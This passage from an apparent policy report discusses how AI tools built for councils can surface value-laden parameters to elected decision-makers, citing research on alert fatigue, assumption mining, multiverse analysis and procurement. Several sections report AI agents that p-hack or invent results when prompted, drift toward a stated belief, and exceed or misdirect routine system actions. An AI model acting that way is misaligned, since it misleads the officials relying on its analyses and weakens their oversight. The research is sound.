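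Ignoring a useless alert does no harm in itself, but *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit, so that doctors also miss the alerts that matter. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two possible causes: people have too much to process, or they stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. An AI should guard against both by raising few choices at once and by not asking the council about a settled choice again every time it updates the tool.

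*Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites research in which doctors' acceptance of alerts fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a visit. If councillors responded the same way and always acted on a flag that arrived alone, they would act on an average of 1.4 flags out of two, 1.5 out of three, and 0.4 out of ten, so they would act on fewer flags if they got ten than if they got one, even if all ten were important.

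Councillors may well have more patience for flags than doctors have for alerts. A doctor sees alerts all day while treating patients, whereas a council might commission one tool a year and have a month to think about it. We shouldn't treat three as the ideal number of flags, but councillors are unlikely to read the fortieth as carefully as the first.

How prominent a flag is also matters. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports how often a hospital's alerts led to the interception of a prescription:

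| Level of alert | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The levels covered different kinds of problems, so the labels don't explain the whole difference. Still, an AI that mentions the tie-break in a list of minor notes has probably not told the council about it in any useful sense.

The harm from flagging too little is harder to see. A councillor can dismiss an unnecessary flag in a minute, but she can't object to a choice she never hears about. This is a reason to set a low threshold for flagging, as with any check where missed errors do serious harm. But not every doubtful case should be flagged, because each flag takes attention from the others, and someone could deliberately hide the tie-break by flagging everything.

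### Whose objections count

An AI could look for disputed parameters by searching news reports, council minutes and complaints, but this would find the disputes raised by people who are already organised. Pensioners' groups may well have written to the council about how it counts income, but people who apply on paper have no association, and most of them don't know that a tie-break exists. If the AI assumed they agreed because they hadn't complained, it would leave out the people who most need somebody to raise the issue.

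Asking a panel may not help. PBL cautions that its agreement scores can hide controversy, because an assumption most people would make scores well even when a minority strongly objects. Paper applicants are 2% of the total, so a panel of 20 that matched the applicants would probably include at most one of them.

The AI should therefore describe the effect in plain words and ask whether the people who lose would have a reasonable complaint. The description "You applied on time, but we took a week to type in your form" shows that they would. The AI can misjudge what people care about, so the council should also ask a few paper applicants.

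Controversy can also be fake. Saltelli and colleagues cite the tobacco companies, which exaggerated scientific uncertainty about whether smoking damages health, and David Michaels's account of how American industry did the same to prevent stricter limits on workers' exposure to beryllium, a toxic metal. If an AI counted objections, a roofing company could turn a routine technical standard into a political question by sending thousands of letters. People can also reopen questions to delay decisions. Critics of a 2006 American proposal for stricter rules on risk assessment saw it as an attempt to slow regulators down in the name of transparency.

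The content of an objection is a better guide to whether a parameter should be flagged than the number of people who make it. The AI can ask whether the objection identifies someone who loses and a setting that informed people could defend. The tobacco companies disputed whether smoking causes cancer, which is a factual question no matter how much publicity the dispute gets. Beryllium is a harder case because how much of it makes workers ill is a fact, but how much illness to accept for cheaper production is a political choice, even when industry has exaggerated the uncertainty. An AI should flag that choice without overstating the scientific doubt.

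### Who sets the cut-off for flagging

Deciding which parameters to flag requires a cut-off, and choosing that cut-off is itself a value judgment. An AI that ignores any setting affecting fewer than 5% of recipients has decided that the people who apply on paper don't matter enough to flag. It could flag the cut-off too, but then it would need a rule for which cut-offs to flag, and another rule for choosing that rule.

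American presidents have openly disagreed about a cut-off of this kind. The $100 million figure lasted from 1993 until April 2023, when President Biden raised it to $200 million, according to *Economically significant rules* by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation. Ballotpedia's *Significant rule* records that President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which restored the old figure. Prices have more than doubled since 1993, so $100 million now covers much smaller regulations than it did then. Changing the definition of significant now also affects a second policy, because OIRA's *Final Accounting for Fiscal Year 2025 under EO 14192* counts a new regulation under Trump's deregulation order only if it imposes costs and meets that definition.

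No procedure can remove the value judgement from the cut-off, but the regress can end with a rule that the council debates in place of all 400 parameters and that voters can look up. The council might tell its AI to flag any setting that changes more than 1% of recipients or changes any group's chance of a grant by more than a tenth. That would catch the income definition and the tie-break but not the seed. The rule would also need a minimum group size, or a single unlucky household could count as a group.

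The body that decides which parameters to flag should not be one that benefits from flagging fewer. A data team does benefit, because each flag interrupts its work. If the AI's developer sets the rule, every town that uses the model may get the same one without voting on it. In the United States, OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, makes the final decision on which ones are significant, according to the Center for Effective Government, a watchdog group. This stops an agency from declaring its own work unimportant. But OIRA answers to the president, who has political aims, so moving the decision outside the agency doesn't make it neutral.

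The elected council has the best claim to set the rule for its own tools, within the limits of national law. But councillors may prefer not to know about an awkward choice, so somebody outside the council should check the parameters the AI didn't flag. An auditor could examine a random sample of them, much as the French benefit offices check random claimants. If eight of 400 unflagged parameters deserved a flag, a sample of 40 would have a 57% chance of including at least one. If the auditor found a tie-break that had deprived 150 people of grants, the council would have a good reason to change its rule.

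## Ways an AI can show the choices it faces

Once the council's AI has found that the tie-break in its grants tool should be flagged, it has to show the choice to someone who can make it. An AI can do this in four main ways, and can combine them.

| Method | What the AI starts with | What it does | What the council gets | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking before building | The request | Looks for gaps and asks about them | Questions, then a program that follows the answers | The AI asks about the wrong things |
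| Recording assumptions | The request and the finished program | Lists each choice the request left open | A list linked to lines of code | The list is incomplete, or nobody reads it |
| Showing outcomes | The data and a range for each setting | Runs many combinations of settings | A spread of results | Somebody reports only the result they like |
| Leaving a parameter unset | A list of choices reserved for someone else | Builds a program that won't run without them | A program with a blank in it | Work stops, or the wrong person fills the blank |

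### Asking before building

The tie-break is easiest to raise before anyone has written code or grown attached to a result. The AI reads the request, looks for gaps and asks, for example, which households should come first if several have the same number of points.

*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) describes several tools that show programmers the choices an AI faces. ClarifyGPT checks whether programs written from the same request are consistent and asks questions if they aren't, so it may miss a gap in the request that the model always fills the same way. TiCoder writes small test cases and has the user accept or reject them, which could suit councillors well. Suppose Mrs Smit and her neighbour have equal points and one grant is left. Mrs Smit's paper form arrived on 1 March, but the office didn't type it in until 8 March, and her neighbour applied online on 5 March. A councillor can say who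 should get the grant without knowing what a tie-break is.

An AI that asks questions before it starts has to guess which choices will come up. On 30 programming tasks, Wu compared ways of identifying the choices in a finished program. The measure, F1, is 1 if a method finds every choice and invents none, and it falls towards 0 as the method misses or invents more choices. Questions that a model would ask before coding scored 0.37, while a structured list of the choices in the finished code scored 0.59. This comparison slightly understates the value of questions, since a good question can keep a choice from reaching the code. But questions asked at the start would miss a problem that the AI may discover only when it opens the data, such as paper forms being entered into the system a week late.

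### Recording assumptions beside the code

Wu's own system, AssumptionMiner, lets the model make its choices and then lists them. It counts something as an implicit assumption if the request doesn't state it, the program acts on it, and another choice would also have satisfied the request but made the program behave differently. Even short programs contain several. GPT-4o wrote seven lines with four assumptions when asked for a function that finds two numbers in a list that add up to a target. One assumption was that the function should return the positions of the numbers, not the numbers.

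The system works in five steps:

1. A language model writes the program.
2. A model reads the request and the program, and lists every decision that the request didn't require, with a realistic alternative for each.
3. The system stores each decision as a record with a description, a reason, the alternatives and a severity rating.
4. The system searches the program for the lines that carry out each decision.
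5. If the user changes a record, a model rewrites only those lines.

Wu tested it on 180 programming tasks with deliberately vague requests. Every program contained at least two assumptions, with an average of 3.8 and a total of 676. GPT-4o wrote the reference lists Wu used to score other models. Two developers, one of them Wu, checked the lists for 30 tasks and accepted 109 of 111 assumptions, but nobody checked the lists for the other 150 tasks by hand.

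The best combination of models that hadn't helped write the reference lists scored 0.816 when it only had to find an assumption of the right category, and 0.66 when it also had to name the same decision as the reference list. A list like this would be useful to the council, but not as a complete record. The models tended to miss assumptions that left few traces in the code, such as an empty table of users that meant the program would lose its record of every user when it closed, and a cut-off of 0.5 inside a library leaves even fewer traces.

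Wu also changed one assumption in each program and compared ways of updating the code.

| Method | Size of edit (0 = unchanged, 1 = completely different) | Programs that were still valid code |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting only the linked lines | 0.24 | 83% |
| Having a model edit the whole program | 0.31 | 100% |
| Writing the program again | 0.55 | 100% |

Small edits are easier to check, but rewriting only the linked lines broke one program in six, usually because another part of the program still relied on the old assumption. A council would probably do better to let the model edit the whole program and then compare the two versions. "Valid" is also a low standard, since it means only that the code has no syntax errors, and a valid program can still ignore the change.

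AssumptionMiner sorts assumptions into six categories, none of them political: input checks, data format, error handling, storage, performance and security. Wu built the categories from ordinary programming tasks and doesn't claim that they cover every setting. But an AI that used them for the grants tool might file the tie-break under data format, with a low severity rating, because it is one line of code that sorts a list. The records have no fields for who gains, who loses or who may decide. A developer could add those fields in an afternoon, though nobody knows yet how well models would fill them in.

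### Showing outcomes across settings

Multiverse analysis means running an analysis under many defensible combinations of choices and reporting all the results. This can show how much each assumption matters, which a list of assumptions doesn't. The difficulty is the number of combinations, since ten settings with two options each give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million.

Researchers have sometimes sampled the possible combinations of analysis choices by giving many teams the same data. In one well-known project, 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found statistically significant evidence that they do, and nine didn't. Such projects take months or years, but AI can now imitate them quickly and cheaply. A council that asks an AI whether a policy works will usually get only one of the possible answers, with no sign of the others.

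In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had four language models test three hypotheses: the one about referees, one about whether AI speeds up programmers, and one about whether people who watch more television news have more consistent political views. The researchers fixed the quantity each analysis had to estimate, but let the models choose how to clean the data, what to control for and which statistical method to use. Some prompts were neutral, some described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible, and some instructed the model to look for support. The strongest version encouraged the model to try analyses until one supported the hypothesis, a practice called p-hacking.

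Another AI audited 4,946 runs for invented results and invalid methods, and 3,303 passed. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between the most sceptical prompt and the one that encouraged p-hacking by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The audit rejected 57% of the runs with the p-hacking prompt and 21% of those with the sceptical one, which narrowed the difference but did not remove it. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

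Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a stated belief can be enough to change an AI agent's analysis. They studied whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state, a question that 42 human research teams had already analysed. Anti-immigration teams tended to find that it does, while pro-immigration teams tended to find the reverse. The researchers gave each AI agent one of these views in a short paragraph and told them all to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report.

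The two camps of agents produced estimates that differed by 0.020 on average, or 72% of the human gap of 0.028. When the researchers shuffled the immigration figures so that they had no real link to people's attitudes, the estimates still differed by 0.008. The agents' results were nearly identical at first and diverged as they worked. When a simple model gave a small negative effect, an agent with anti-immigration views treated it as evidence, while one with pro-immigration views attributed it to differences between countries and tried something else.

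The most influential choice was how to measure immigration. Analyses that counted all immigrants living in a country tended to find less support for welfare, while those that counted new arrivals tended to find more. Neither measure is a mistake, and a minister who read a report based on one would have no reason to ask about the other.

Review didn't catch this because reviewers judged each report separately, and most were individually sound. The study covered four questions, including whether coffee is good for you, and 137 of the 160 reports (86%) passed review by a different company's AI. Human experts saw 40 reports, and a majority passed 31 of them, though individual experts often disagreed.

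The two studies seem to conflict over whether a belief alone changes much. Miao and colleagues' agents each saw 100 results before choosing one, so a mild preference had many chances to affect the outcome. That may explain the difference, but the studies also used different models and questions.

### How unusual is the reported answer?

Miao and colleagues propose a number, the m-value, to show where a reported result lies among the results that other defensible analyses would have given. If t is the reported result, then

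m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result of t or lower) and (share with a result of t or higher).

The more familiar p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect and we repeated the same analysis on new data. The m-value measures how extreme the result is compared with the results of other analyses of the same data. An m near 1 means the result is close to the middle of that range, and an m near 0 means hardly any other analysis gives a result as extreme.

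The researchers ran 60 agents on the immigration question, 20 with each of the two opposing views and 20 with no stated view. The agents logged every statistical model they tried, about 6,000 in all, and 4,392 of these passed review. One human team had reported a very strong negative effect, and its m-value was 0.03. About 66 of the 4,392 analyses, or 1.5%, found an effect at least as negative, and the m-value is double that share.

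If the human teams' results had been typical of these analyses, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05. Instead, 13.5% did, as did 40% of the statistically significant results. Miao and colleagues think this is consistent with selective reporting. It could also mean that people and AI agents consider different analyses reasonable, although about 80% of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents also used.

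The m-value depends on which analyses go into the comparison. Suppose 20 of 1,000 analyses give a result as high as the reported one, so m is 0.04, twice that share. If somebody adds another 1,000 analyses and 200 of those are as high, the share becomes 220 of 2,000 and m rises to 0.22, although the data and the reported result haven't changed. Miao and colleagues accept this and want researchers to declare how they generated the comparison. When they rebuilt the comparison with another company's agents, the ranking of the human results barely changed, but both sets of agents may share assumptions that other people would reject.

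A low m-value also doesn't make a result wrong, and the measure doesn't help in choosing between values. If 95% of the defensible rules for repair grants gave people who applied on paper fewer grants than the council wanted, the council could still adopt one of the remaining 5%, because being in the majority doesn't give a rule a democratic mandate.

### Choices that no checklist contains

Somebody has to know that a choice exists before an AI can vary it. Bertran and colleagues sorted the decisions in their referee analyses using a fixed list of 21 types. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) examined part of the data and found that a third of 1,120 decisions didn't fit the list.

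ForkSCOPE builds its list from the analyses themselves. A language model splits each program into decisions and matches them to the written report. It groups decisions that would have the same effect, even if analysts described them differently. Then it checks whether a competent analyst could make two given decisions in the same program. If not, they are rival answers to one question, which Balaji and colleagues call a fork.

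In 204 AI analyses and 19 human ones, the system found 317 decision points. Only 17 of them came up in at least a quarter of the analyses and also divided the analysts. The list that Bertran and colleagues had used lacked 60% of the decisions that analysts faced most often. About 7% to 9% of decisions appeared in the code but not in the report, though this estimate is unreliable because it roughly doubled when a different model did the reading.

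The number of forks also varied from 281 to 317 across repeated runs on the same input. But all 40 forks that more than ten analyses reached in one complete run appeared unchanged in another, so the system is more stable for the forks that matter most. Processing the 223 analyses cost $804, and the system's designers haven't yet tested it with users.

A council could have several AIs build its grants tool and use a system like this to compare the results. The system would identify the tie-break rule as a choice if some tools favoured older houses and others favoured forms submitted earlier. It wouldn't show an alternative that none of the tools included, such as letting tenants apply.

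### Choices about what the question means

Some choices come before any data, such as whether the grants are meant to protect people's health or to preserve old buildings. This choice affects which households should get points, but an AI can't vary it from low to high like a numerical setting.

*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a person's open question and presents a series of decisions about how to frame it, what to assume and what to value. Each decision has several options, which lead to different answers. In one example, a landlord asks an AI assistant how to push out a tenant who has no formal lease. The person judging how the assistant should reply first decides what the landlord probably wants, which could be the lawful procedure, an illegal eviction or just a chance to complain. Later decisions cover what harm a reply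 could do and whether to refuse.

A second AI checks each decision for problems such as missing options and options that commit the user to something their descriptions leave out. Checking for the second problem would be valuable for a council. For example, an option called "help the oldest houses" would fail the check if the program also ranked houses of unknown age last.

Fifteen people tried the system on philosophy, rules for AI assistants or poetry. They first did a task with a more ordinary method, such as ChatGPT, and then used the new system. They said it helped them see the decisions behind an answer, explore other answers and understand how the answers were related. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the group was small and everyone used the new system second. A second attempt at an essay often helps, whatever the tool.

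The system also generates more decisions than a user can practically read, averaging 60 for a philosophical question and 464 for a poem. Users see only the ones on the path they follow, which works for a person exploring an idea. A committee with 20 minutes for the grants tool would need a much shorter path, and the AI would have to choose it.

### Leaving a parameter unset

An AI can also build a tool but leave one setting undecided. To do this, it needs a list of the choices that belong to someone else, such as the housing committee. It can then write the program to look for the committee's decision about ties and stop with an explanation if there isn't one. Jeffrey's proposal to report probabilities similarly leaves a threshold unset.

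Before ForkSCOPE analyses anything, it interviews the researcher about its own settings and shows each choice on a card with its consequences. It records each answer as decided, defaulted or unknown, and at certain points it stops until a person responds. A council should use the same three labels, because a year later they would show whether the committee chose to favour the oldest houses or just never changed the default setting.

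The AI has to test the program with some rule for ties, and that rule can easily end up in the finished tool. So it should test every option and leave none of them in place. An official in a hurry may type in whatever makes the program run, so the program should require a name and a reference to the decision.

Leaving a choice blank for the committee makes people wait. If the committee doesn't meet for six weeks, thousands of households may go without a new roof during that time because of a rule that affects a few hundred. The AI can limit the harm by letting the program pay everyone whose grant doesn't depend on the missing answer. Even with the income definition, which changes 2,400 recipients, the other 7,600 get a grant whichever definition the committee chooses.

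### A flag for the home-repair grants

The AI could combine these methods when it flags the tie-break, by asking a question, recording the assumption, showing the outcomes and stating what happens to the grants in the meantime. Suppose points have already settled 9,600 of the 10,000 grants, and the AI has also found a third rule, which dates paper forms from the day they arrived.

| Part of the flag | What the housing committee reads |
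|---|---|
| The choice | 700 households have the same number of points, and only 400 grants are left for them. The scheme's rules don't say who comes first. |
| Option A | The oldest houses come first. 200 of the 500 paper applicants get a grant (40%), and 9,800 of the 24,500 online applicants (40%). |
| Option B | The forms that the office entered first come first. 50 paper applicants get a grant (10%), and 9,950 online applicants (41%). |
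| Option C | The forms that arrived first come first. 190 paper applicants get a grant (38%), and 9,810 online applicants (40%). |
| Who is affected | Mainly people who applied on paper. The office took about a week to enter their forms, so B treats them as late. |
| What the AI would pick, and why | C, because nobody should lose a place while the office types in a form. The best argument against C is that A sends money to older houses, which may need it more. |
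| Who has authority | The housing committee, which adopted the scheme's rules. The data team can't add to them. |
| If nobody decides | The tool pays the other 9,600 grants and holds back these 400. The council can't easily recover a grant once it has paid for a roof. |

The committee can read this in about two minutes without knowing anything about software. The figures come from running the tool three times.

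The committee should weigh the AI's reason for picking C as an argument, not treat it as an account of how the AI made that choice. Ye and colleagues cite research showing that the reasoning a model writes out often doesn't match the computation that produced its answer. The quality of the reason should still count for or against C, however the model reached its answer.

### How a flag can steer the answer

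Even this flag influences the committee's choice, because it leaves out a lottery among the 700 households. Some councillors might prefer a lottery to all three options, but few will think of it if the flag doesn't mention it.

The order in which an AI lists the options may also affect which one people choose. There is little direct evidence about this for AI flags, but there is some from elections. *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Ho and Imai, 2008) studied California, which draws lots for the order of names on its ballots. In general elections, the order had no significant effect on major-party candidates, but minor-party candidates and those in non-partisan races won more votes when listed first. People seem to rely on order when they have little other information, as would a councillor who has never thought about tie-breaks. The AI could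 easily give councillors copies with the options in different orders.

Wording is harder to fix. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) described a disease expected to kill 600 people. When a programme was described as saving 200 of them for certain, 72% of people preferred it to a gamble. When the same programme was described as leaving 400 to die, 22% preferred it. An AI could write that option B "takes grants from 150 paper applicants" or that it "gives 150 more grants to people whose forms were ready", and both would be true compared with option A. The flag above gives the number of grants to each group under every option, so that no option is treated as the baseline.

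People are probably most drawn to the recommended option, particularly if rejecting it takes extra work, as overriding a default did in Allegheny County. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that users of its programming tool approve 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may deserve approval, but Anthropic gives approval fatigue as a reason for offering a mode with fewer of them. If councillors treated the AI's flags the same way, the AI would in effect be setting the parameters again, while a committee was formally responsible for them.

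The AI can show its recommendation only after each councillor has noted a first choice. Councillors can still change their minds, and the council can see how often they do. This is better than leaving the recommendation out, because the AI may have noticed something that busy councillors would miss, and a preference it doesn't state could still affect how it describes the options.

An official can also influence what an AI flags through the instructions they give it. Bertran and colleagues' results suggest that hinting at the preferred answer may have little effect, but asking the AI to find support for a particular option could have a large one. They want researchers to publish their prompts along with their code and data, and a committee should likewise see the instructions that produced a flag.

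Showing outcomes can also lead people to pick a method for the answer it gives. To prevent this, ForkSCOPE shows researchers how much each choice matters but hides which option would push the result up or down. That is sensible for a factual question, such as whether referees are biased, because the answer doesn't depend on what anyone wants. But the committee choosing a rule for the grants has to see who would get the money, because that is a large part of the reason to prefer one rule. If a councillor could see results for each street, though, she might choose the rule that suits her own. The flag should therefore describe groups, such as paper applicants, and leave out names and addresses.

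### Do models notice when to ask?

An AI can flag a choice only if it notices it. Wu cites a test called HumanEvalComm, which gave models programming tasks that were ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. The models usually wrote code instead of asking a question.

Ji and colleagues gave programming agents, which can act as well as write, 69 routine jobs on computer systems, such as deleting old files or restarting a service. Each job came in 32 versions, 2,208 in all, which varied in how clearly the instruction described the action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether a mistake would spread to a shared system. The correct action was the same in every version of a job. The researchers turned off the prompts for a person to confirm each command, but an agent could still reply with a question or decline to act.

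When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than the job required in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent. (The abstract gives the same figures as shares of all runs.) Vague descriptions of the target, such as "the old one" when there were several, caused most of the wrong choices. Signs that a mistake would be widespread and irreversible hardly made the agents more cautious. This is a problem for flagging, because an AI should be most willing to stop and ask when nobody can undo the result.

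These were technical jobs, and an agent that deletes the wrong file may still recognise a dispute over welfare. But the council's request gives the agent fewer clues. A careful reader could notice that "the old one" is vague, while the request for a grants tool doesn't mention ties.

The council can rely less on the AI's judgement by requiring a list of assumptions with every tool, whether or not the AI has flagged any. It can also have a second model from another company read the finished program. In Wu's test, two models working alone found 75% and 73% of the assumptions by category. Their combined lists covered 82%, so a person would have to find the rest.

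## Who decides once a choice is visible

When the AI flagged the choice about home-repair grants, it named the housing committee as the body with authority. But the flag will first reach whoever asked for the tool, usually an official. She can pass it on, answer it herself or ignore it. Even if she wants to pass it on, it may not be obvious who should get it.

The threshold in the council's fraud tool is a harder case, because no rule establishes who sets it. Suppose the flag presents a choice between 500 visits and 2,000. At least five kinds of decision-maker could make that choice.

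| Decider | Authority | Speed | Knowledge | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official using the tool | Only what the council has delegated | Minutes | Knows the daily work | Answers to a manager, and claimants rarely learn her name |
| Minister or head of a committee | Can set policy within the law | Days or weeks | Depends on briefings | Answers to parliament or the council |
| Legislature or full council | The widest | Months or years | Hears many interests but has little time for detail | Answers to voters |
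| Court | Can reject an unlawful choice but usually can't pick the new number | Years, and only if somebody sues | Mostly what is in the official record | Gives public reasons, and a higher court can overrule it |
| Panel of affected people | None, unless somebody grants it | Weeks or months | Knows what a visit or a late payment is like | Nobody can vote it out |

A sensible procedure would use several of them. The official can choose settings that the council could easily undo, such as the order of a weekly list. An elected committee should choose between 500 and 2,000 visits after hearing from a panel of people whom inspectors have visited. Taxpayers are also affected, so the panel has a better claim to advise than to decide. But the council can ignore an adviser, as happened in Amsterdam, so the committee should have to answer the panel's objections in writing.

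Whoever decides should be identifiable. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) proposes that a named person should answer for every policy decision to which a language model contributes, and that governments should choose their models and settings deliberately instead of accepting a supplier's defaults.

### When buying software makes policy

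Governments often buy their tools, so a supplier may have made the choice before any official sees a flag. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue in *Procurement as Policy* that buying such a tool can amount to making policy without the procedures that policy requires.

American rules require agencies to consult the public about policy, but they exempt contracts, and usually only a losing bidder can challenge a purchase. A threshold that would require public consultation if an agency wrote it into a regulation can therefore take effect without that consultation if the agency buys a product that contains it.

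Amazon's face-matching software, Rekognition, had a default threshold of 80%, although Amazon recommended 99% for many police uses. When the ACLU tested the software at 80%, it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people in a database of arrests. A police force that kept the default would have adopted Amazon's balance between false positives and false negatives without discussing it.

Agencies may be unable to discuss these choices even if they want to. In a study cited by Mulligan and Bamberger, researchers requested records on six algorithmic programs from 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about how it was developed. Most of the agencies had no record of what problem the software was meant to solve or how to measure its success.

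Courts have already treated similar choices as policy when agencies made them without buying software:

- In 1974 a court ruled that the public should have had a say before the federal parole board adopted a table that turned a prisoner's offence and score into a range of months in prison.
- In 1985 a court found that the Department of Energy had not properly explained its 10% discount rate for savings from efficient appliances.
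- In 1990 a court sent a decision about carbon monoxide monitors in mines back to the regulator, which had analysed false negatives but ignored false positives.

Mulligan and Bamberger conclude that courts should expect the same reasoning about a purchased tool, at least when its settings limit officials' future discretion or reflect a normative choice that the law doesn't dictate. The rulings support this conclusion, but none involved a purchase, so an agency could still argue that it only bought a product to help its staff.

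### Making the politics visible

Publishing a program's code doesn't tell most people that it contains a political choice. Mulligan and Bamberger want "political visibility", meaning that the public is shown where a technical decision involves a policy judgement. They propose published impact assessments, public meetings with independent experts, and prototypes that let people change a setting and see the effect. They acknowledge that "who decides is itself a political matter", so no expert can settle in advance which settings involve policy judgements.

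Agencies would need technical help to do this. Mulligan and Bamberger hoped two federal teams, 18F and the US Digital Service, would provide it. The Trump administration renamed the Digital Service the US DOGE Service in January 2025 and closed 18F that March, so the proposal now needs another source of expertise.

They also recommend contestable design, in which software shows users its value-laden settings and lets them question or change those settings during use. The policing software HunchLab, for example, lets each community decide how much more important it is to prevent a murder than a burglary. Rekognition could similarly have no default threshold and require each police force to choose one during setup.

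However, contestable design mainly gives power to the staff who use the software. If every inspector could change the council's threshold, two claimants with the same score might get different treatment. Staff should be able to see the threshold and report problems with it, but the committee should control it. Claimants, who never use the software, need a separate way to object.

### What a court can see

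A court can review a decision only if the record shows what officials considered. Talbert (2026) argues in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* that mandatory digital systems shape this record. American disability examiners must use a program called eCAT, which leads them through a series of screens and produces the official explanation of their decision. If the program has no place for a legally valid line of reasoning, the explanation will omit it, and a judge may never learn that the software excluded it.

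The same could happen with the repair grants. If the form for reviewing a refusal has no field for "we entered this application late", an official can't record that reason. A judge would see a complete form and have no cause to ask about the delay.

Talbert's stronger example is Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which removed "release" from the recommendations its risk-assessment software could make. One study estimated that this halved releases. Talbert argues that a change to a system may need formal rulemaking if three conditions are met: officials must use the system in decisions about protected interests, its structure limits the lawful reasoning they can use, and that structure becomes part of the record.

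His test would cover a missing field better than it would cover a threshold. He excludes threshold adjustments that neither limit reasoning nor materially affect outcomes. Moving the council's threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 would quadruple the visits, so the exclusion wouldn't apply. But the change might not meet the second condition of his test, because inspectors would still be free to reason for themselves. The council could help a future court by keeping the flag, the options and the committee's reasons in the official record.

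### What current rules require

The European Union, Canada and Britain all require some public bodies to document their tools, but none requires an elected body to choose a threshold or weight.

| | Must the public see thresholds, weights and defaults? | Must anyone justify them? | Must anyone put them to a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | The supplier must explain key design choices in a file for regulators | No |
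| Canada's directive | No, though it requires a published assessment | Partly, through a question about trade-offs | Ministers or senior officials approve some systems as a whole |
| UK transparency standard | No specific field for them | Not individually | No |

Under the EU's AI Act, a public body must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses most kinds of high-risk system, which include tools that assess eligibility for benefits. The assessment covers how the body will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what could harm them, how people will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong. A body could complete the assessment without mentioning a threshold. The supplier must state what the system is designed to optimise in a technical file, which is available to regulators but not to the public.

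These duties were to begin in August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so there is no record of compliance yet.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete and publish an algorithmic impact assessment before they use a system. In the questionnaire, departments are asked which trade-offs they considered between clients' interests and the programme's objectives. This comes close to asking how heavily they weighed each kind of error, but they can answer in general terms. In April 2024 Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University, published a list of about 300 uses of AI in the federal government, when the official register held 18 assessments. The government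 replied that not every use needs an assessment, so the gap doesn't show how many departments broke the rule.

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for describing a tool's purpose, data, performance and human review in a public register. It is mandatory for central government departments and many of their associated bodies. The UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows bodies to withhold information that could harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people game the system. An agency could easily argue that its fraud threshold is exempt on one of these grounds.

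The register has grown. The UK Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* announced 36 records in May 2025, and *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's website, puts the total at 125 by April 2026. The article also reports that the government met its promise to publish a record for every relevant tool that departments had identified by March 2025. That promise did not cover the departments' associated bodies, and it relied on departments to identify their own tools. The article cites no independent check that departments had found them all.

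Compulsory disclosure can also produce documents of little use. Australia has required federal agencies to publish AI transparency statements since February 2025. *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), from the Australian research centre ADM+S, reports that many of these statements are hard to find or contain nothing meaningful.

### Letting people set the weights

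412 Food Rescue, a food charity in Pittsburgh, went further than disclosure and let some of the people affected choose an algorithm's weights. Its volunteers deliver unsold food from shops to organisations such as food pantries. Staff matched donations to recipients by hand, often according to convenience, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas could mean longer drives for volunteers, so any algorithm would have to weigh need against distance.

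Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, worked with the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations for a year. Each participant saw pairs of organisations that differed in things like distance, local poverty and the time since their last donation, and chose which should get the food. A program then estimated the weights behind those choices, using the formula

U(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

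where each x is a fact about an organisation, each β is the weight the participant seems to give it, and U is the organisation's score. Suppose someone's answers imply that each ten minutes of driving subtracts one point and each ten percentage points of poverty adds two. An organisation 30 minutes away in an area with 50% poverty would score 7, and one ten minutes away with 20% poverty would score 3.

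Participants could also assign their own points to each fact. They then compared the two models, with examples of the decisions each would produce, and chose the one that represented them better. For each new donation, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings into a list of recommendations for the staff.

In tests on past donations, the combined algorithm chose needier recipients than the staff had, without making deliveries less efficient. Participants trusted the algorithm and considered it fair, and building their own models helped reveal inconsistencies in the staff's decisions. These results are encouraging, but they come from a small group of volunteers, and tests on past data can't show how the charity's partners would have responded to the new matches.

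Of the 23 people who began, 15 completed all the individual sessions, and all but one participant were white. The people who eat the food didn't take part. Lee and colleagues explain that they generally knew nothing about how the deliveries worked and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff from the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. That was practical, but a pantry manager might value a large, regular delivery more than her clients would.

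### Combining the votes is another value choice

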